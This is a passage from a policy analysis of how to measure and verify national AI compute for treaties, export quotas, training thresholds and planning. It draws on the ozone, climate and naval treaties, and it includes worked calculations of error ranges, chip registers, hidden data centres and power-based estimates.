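Hooker recommends thresholds that change with the models released each year, together with an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A moving threshold would stay current, but a developer planning a training run would not know in advance whether the run would exceed it. Heim and Koessler would keep a simple compute threshold as a first filter and use tests of the finished model to decide which safeguards it needs.

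Legislators have already provided for revisions. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, and from 2027 California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. An export agency can move even faster, as the four American rules since January 2025 show. A treaty is slower to change, because a state that has built its industry up to the old ceiling has to agree to a lower one.

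## What measure would suit each decision?

Governments have had to add up different kinds of things before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits dozens of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited six kinds of greenhouse gas, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships. Each time, negotiators agreed on a common unit, and companies or navies then looked for ways around it.

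### Weighting chemicals and gases

The Montreal Protocol gives each chemical a weight called its ozone-depleting potential, the damage that a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of the refrigerant CFC-11. Halon 1301, a fire-fighting gas, has a weight of 10. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, the treaty text that the UN Environment Programme publishes, a country multiplies the amount of each chemical by its weight, adds up the results and calculates:

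consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol adds up weighted amounts separately for each group of similar chemicals, and each group has its own limit. A country can't make up for extra halon by giving up CFCs, so a doubtful weight affects only its own group's total. Since 1993, countries have also been unable to subtract exports to states outside the treaty when calculating their consumption.

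The weak points of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* were in its definitions. Its definition of production excludes recycled chemicals and any chemical that a maker destroys by an approved method or uses up in making other chemicals. In the 1990s smugglers exploited the recycling exemption by labelling new CFCs as recycled.

Governments can revise the weights without ratifying a new treaty. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records a 1995 change that lowered the weight of the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. The change was easy to accept because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group and each country's limit is a share of its own past use. The weight therefore applies to both the limit and the use counted against it, and cancels, as TPP does in the American quota for H200s.

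The ozone treaty also has a check that doesn't depend on anyone's declarations. In 2018 scientists who measure CFC-11 in the air reported that emissions had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Air sampling can't provide a similar check on AI chips.

The Kyoto Protocol weighted gases by global warming potential, which compares the warming a tonne of each gas causes over 100 years with that of a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but it would have counted as 56 over 20 years, and scientific evidence can't settle which period matters more. Weighting chips is difficult for the same reason, because an H20 is equivalent to 0.15 of an H100 for large-scale training and as much as 1.19 for generating text.

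The Kyoto Protocol fixed the weights of greenhouse gases for each commitment period. Scientists raised methane's weight to 25 before the first period ended in 2012, but the new value applied only to the next period, so it didn't change the targets countries were already trying to meet.

Fixed weights still let refrigerant factories, mainly in China and India, profit from destroying a by-product called HFC-23. Destroying one tonne could earn them credits for 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The destruction cost very little, and the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant. Critics accused some factories of making extra HFC-23 to destroy it, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

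### Weighing battleships

The naval negotiators measured fleets in tons. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the official American printing of the treaty in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives totals for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

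The treaty's negotiators first had to decide what to weigh, because a warship is much heavier with full tanks. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains that the Americans objected to counting fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific and carried more of it than, for example, Italian ships in the Mediterranean. The treaty therefore used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". No ship ever sailed in that condition, but any navy could calculate it. Peak operations per second is a similar unit because it can be calculated for any chip, even though chips rarely sustain that rate in practice.

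Tonnage doesn't measure a ship's guns, so the treaty also barred any capital ship from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying a gun above 16 inches.

Smaller warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, a US Navy page, notes that their numbers had no limit. Navies responded by building cruisers to both limits, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to sit just under the American thresholds. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), the London treaty of 1930 closed this gap for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy refused to sign that part. The 1930 treaty also needed a separate definition of displacement for submarines, which appears in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

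The treaty let navies add 3,000 tons to an existing ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. The Americans applied this to two battlecruisers they were converting into aircraft carriers, listing them at 33,000 tons each when they weighed 36,000, while Japan cheated outright. Naval Gazing's author estimates, in a reply to a reader, that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by giving false figures for how deep a ship sat in the water.

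The limits still had an effect. Naval Gazing argues that it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton one with bigger guns.

Two other parts of the naval treaties would work well for chips. Owners had to make a discarded ship unfit for war within six months and finish scrapping it within 18, and the treaty listed the parts they had to remove. Members also agreed to meet after eight years to consider technical change. A later treaty, signed in 1936, let members exceed some limits if a country outside the treaty did.

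### What a governance measure needs

These cases, and the history of American chip rules, suggest five requirements:

- *Other parties can check it.* They can repeat the calculation from evidence they are able to collect.
- *It is hard to game.* Redesigning or relabelling a machine doesn't lower its score much unless the machine also becomes less useful.
- *It has an agreed rule for revision.* Everyone knows who can change the weights, when, and from what date.
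- *It carries an error range.* Officials know how far above or below a limit the true figure could be.
- *It is simple enough to negotiate.* Ministers can understand what they are giving up.

No measure can fully meet all five. A single number is simple but easy to design around. Every characteristic that officials add closes a loophole but gives negotiators one more thing to argue about. Frequent revision keeps the weights accurate, but a state that plans several years ahead wants them to stay fixed. Kyoto's rule of changing weights only between periods is a reasonable compromise, though it means using values that everyone knows are out of date.

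Checking a country's compute also conflicts with secrecy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the number of chips in use, their energy consumption and their location among the things inspectors could verify. It also warns that even this basic information could reveal other strategic secrets. An air force could use an inspector's full list of data centres to choose targets.

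An error range is hard to use in law because a treaty body has to decide whether a country has broken a limit. The Washington treaty allowed no margin for error in tonnage, although each navy measured its older ships in its own way.

### Four measures for four decisions

The measures below are new proposals that no government uses. They combine parts of those treaties, American export rules and the methods of statistical offices. The chip specifications in the examples are real, but the fleets and limits are invented.

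| Decision | Measure | Who reports, and how often | When weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ceiling | Chips on the territory, added up by TPP and again by memory bandwidth | Each state, site by site, twice a year | Every three years, for the next period only |
| Export quota | A yearly account of chips in and out, compared with a physical count | Exporters every quarter, the importing state every year | Once a year, along with the quota |
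| Training threshold | Operations that each large cluster can deliver in 90 days | Operators, when a cluster opens or grows | When developers' typical utilisation changes |
| National plan | Hours of computing that each group of users receives | The statistical office, every year | Every year, with each year linked to the last |

#### A treaty ceiling

A ceiling on national compute would use two totals, both in H100s:

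operations total = Σ n(i) × TPP(i) ÷ 15,824

memory total = Σ n(i) × B(i) ÷ 3.35

n(i) is the number of chips of type i, and B(i) is the memory bandwidth of one such chip in terabytes per second. The divisors are the H100's figures. Using TPP avoids the argument over whether to count Nvidia's Blackwell chips in FP8 or FP4, since both normally give the same TPP.

Suppose the limits are 2 million for operations and 3 million for memory. A country that owned only H100s, H200s or B200s would reach the operations limit first. A country that owned only H20s could hold 13.4 million of them under the operations limit, but only 2.5 million under the memory limit. Nobody has to agree on an exchange rate between operations and memory, just as nobody had to for the tonnage and gun limits on battleships.

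Each state would report the model, number and serial numbers of the chips at every site, along with the owner, the installation date and the size of the power connection. Only inspectors would see that list, while the public would see the two national totals with their error ranges. States could combine sites below, say, 1,000 H100e into a single estimate, because inspectors are unlikely to find them all. A state could remove chips from the list only after an inspector had seen them destroyed or another member had reported receiving them.

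The treaty would list the two weights of every chip model in an annex. A new model would get provisional weights from its data sheet until an independent laboratory had tested it. A panel could revise the annex every three years, but even a small correction would change how much compute countries may hold. If the weight of Huawei's Ascend 910B fell from 0.38 to 0.34, a country with a million of them would gain room for 40,000 more H100e under its ceiling. A rule that offset such changes would lower its ceiling by the same 40,000. Two countries that had started with equal ceilings would then have unequal ones, which at least one government would find hard to defend at home.

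#### An export quota

An exporting government needs to know whether the chips it has licensed are still where it sent them. It can keep an account for each country, close to Montreal's formula:

closing stock = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − destroyed chips

Suppose a country begins the year with 100,000 H100e, imports 60,000, makes none, re-exports 10,000 and destroys 5,000. The account should show 145,000 at the end of the year. If inspectors find only 120,000, then 25,000 are missing, though some may still be in storage. If chips take four months to get from the border to a rack, about 20,000 of the year's imports would be waiting to be installed at any time, so the account needs a separate line for chips in storage, and inspectors need to see the warehouse.

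Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips at its sites than it had imported, so it would have failed such a test. One inspection on delivery isn't enough. Epoch AI lists the 2,400 chips from a $120 million order among the alleged diversions to China, even though it quotes a press report that the order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the site.

The next quota should depend on whichever is higher, the account or the count. Suppose the agreed stock is 200,000 H100e and a country has lost 25,000 chips. The country may import 80,000 more if the government uses the count, or 55,000 if the government uses the account. Only the account gives the importing country a reason to stop smuggling. The Montreal Protocol's rule on non-members would help in the same way, because chips re-exported to a country outside the scheme would stay on the sender's account.

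Both sides of the account would use TPP and memory bandwidth, as the treaty ceiling does. Chips that the country's companies rent abroad would be listed separately, because they never cross its border. The agreed stock would need a yearly review, because the world total is growing fast.

#### A training threshold

A regulator with a threshold on training needs a list of the clusters that could cross it. The capacity of each one is:

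operations in 90 days = H100e × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ H100e × 2.7 × 10^21

The factor of 0.35 is the top of the usual range for the share of peak performance that training reaches, so the result is close to a maximum. At that share, a cluster needs about 3,700 H100 equivalents to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days, and about 37,000 to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

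The list should give each developer's capacity at its largest single site and its combined capacity across all the linked sites it owns or rents. Google has already trained a model across four regions over connections of modest speed, so the combined figure may soon be the realistic one. Regulators could count sites as linked if one customer controls the chips and the sites exchange data during a job, whatever the speed of the connection.

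A measure of capacity should specify a period, because the time available determines how much training a given processing speed allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include numerical limits. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban training above 10^27 operations and cap processing speed at 10^19 operations per second. Anthony Aguirre proposes the same training limit but a speed cap of 10^20. Running at 35% of peak, a cluster at Aguirre's speed cap would reach the training limit in 11 months, while one at Miotti's would take nine years. Inspectors would therefore have much less warning under Aguirre's proposal, even though the training limit is the same.

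The 0.35 would need revising as software improves. If developers regularly reached 45% of peak, the cluster size that matters for the EU threshold would fall from 3,700 to about 2,900 H100e.

#### A national plan

A ministry planning public investment has no opponent to catch. It needs to know what different users get, which is the flow of capital services split by user. Here is an invented country:

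| User | H100e available | Share of time in use | H100e-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, on public clusters | 5,000 | 80% | 35 million |
| Universities, renting abroad | 1,000 | 60% | 5 million |
| Domestic companies | 20,000 | 50% | 88 million |
| Foreign customers of local data centres | 74,000 | 60% | 389 million |

A count by location would give this country 99,000 H100e. Its universities get about 7% of the hours those chips deliver, and foreign customers get more than three quarters. The table should also report the hours that users requested but didn't get, which a chip count can't show.

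Rents are suitable weights here because the ministry buys computing at those prices. The statistical office could update the weights every year and chain the years together, as it does for other index numbers. Each line should also show the user cost. At $12,900 a year for each $30,000 chip, the public clusters would cost about $65 million a year, or $1.84 for every hour a chip is in use, excluding electricity and staff.

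### When the estimate is close to the limit

Suppose the treaty ceiling is 2 million H100e and the best estimate of a country's stock is 1.8 million. The estimate has a 90% range that extends by a factor of 1.5 either way, as Epoch AI's sales estimates usually do, so the true figure probably lies between 1.2 and 2.7 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a breach works out as follows:

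1. The standard deviation is ln(1.5) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.246.
2. The ceiling lies ln(2 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 0.105 above the estimate, which is 0.43 standard deviations.
3. A normal distribution lies above that point about 33% of the time.

A country whose estimate is 10% below the ceiling therefore has about a one-in-three chance of being above it. Other governments could be 95% sure that the country was complying only if its estimate were below 1.33 million, and 95% sure of a breach only if the estimate were above 3 million. Estimates between those two figures would leave compliance in dispute.

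#### Registers and inspections

Better evidence leaves less of the stock to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. (These figures are probably in H100e, since the total matches Epoch AI's H100e total.) Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for.

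The table applies that share to the country with 1.8 million. Its last row assumes a register and inspections together account for 90% of the chips. The calculation treats the count of those chips as exact and assumes the number of remaining chips is known to within a factor of two either way, though that factor is a guess.

| Evidence | Counted | Estimated | Chance of exceeding 2 million | Estimates that leave the answer open |
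|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales estimate only | none | 1.8 million | 33% | 1.33 to 3.0 million |
| Register covering 78% | 1.4 million | 0.4 million | 17% | 1.64 to 2.25 million |
| Register and inspections covering 90% | 1.62 million | 0.18 million | 4% | 1.82 to 2.11 million |

A register is useful only if its entries are accurate. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Their alternative is to verify each chip's location remotely by timing its responses to servers around the world. That would avoid most visits, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, some experts expect such hardware to be produced at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

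#### Hidden sites

The 4% figure is based on the assumption that nobody is hiding chips. If the true declared stock is 1.8 million H100e, a government would have to hide 200,000 more to exceed the ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, because a small building with a row of cooling towers looks odd. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100e looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100e would fit in a shipping container.

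Staying below 10,000 H100e at every site would take more than 20 secret sites, each with its own staff, power supply and chance of a leak. However, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a government tries hard to disguise them, and two or three of the largest of these would be enough. The million chips that might remain unaccounted for worldwide are five times what this country would need.

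The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes mostly from one automatic classifier of satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten say intelligence agencies may do better.

Some treaty drafters have adapted their rules to what inspectors can find. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor clusters above 16 H100e, but its commentary discusses starting with the largest. Under that approach, states would declare data centres above 100,000 H100e within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the following 30 days. The drafters compare this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. They concede that a delay gives states time to hide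 chips.

#### Power data

Electricity readings are precise at the chip level. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites Nvidia's documentation, which gives an error of about 5% for the power its chips report. Converting power to computing adds much more error. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) compares estimates with the measured energy use of H100 servers during training. Estimates from the server's rated power were off by 37% on average, those from the chips' rated power by 27%, and those from a model fitted to measurements by 11%.

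Suppose inspectors had only power data, knew the chip models, and estimated the number of chips with an average error of 11%. If every site's error were in the same direction, the chance that the country was above 2 million would still be about 22%. If the country had 20 equal sites with independent errors, the chance would fall well below 1%. The errors would probably not be independent, because inspectors would use the same model everywhere and a government that wanted to mislead them could run all its sites in the same unusual way. Power data would also miss any chips that were switched off.

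Power data are more useful for checking how owners use declared chips, and so for a training threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which inspectors use power meter readings to estimate how much work a data centre did, then check whether the declared jobs add up to it. A gap could indicate an undeclared training run. The paper treats this as one of six possible layers of verification, along with security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

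Baker and colleagues expect features built into chips to eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They think states could probably get around the technical layers for now, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. The effect of these programmes and interviews on the 33% can't be calculated, because it depends on how many people know about the hidden chips and how loyal those people are.

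### Why not just count chips or megawatts?

With a plain count of chips, inspectors can match serial numbers, and no one has to negotiate how to weight different chips. A count would also be fair if countries bought the same mix.

Countries don't all buy the same models of chip. Feith estimated in June 2026 testimony, posted on the website of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If two countries were each limited to a million chips, the one with Nvidia's could have many times the capacity of the other. Owners would also replace older chips with the largest available, just as navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. Lawyers would have to define a chip, since Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's B200 each join two large pieces of silicon in one package.

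Megawatts are easier to observe from outside and can be added up across different makes of chip without weights. They suit a grid operator and could also work for a short-term agreement. Over a longer period, a megawatt limit would loosen because newer chips do more work per watt. If performance per watt improved 1.4-fold a year, for example, a country that kept replacing its chips could do more than five times as much work after five years without using more electricity. The limit would also allow less computing in a country with less efficient chips, which at present would mean China.

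Both figures still belong on the reporting form because they help inspectors spot false entries. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should draw roughly 10 to 15 megawatts, and if it draws 30, inspectors should ask what else is running there.
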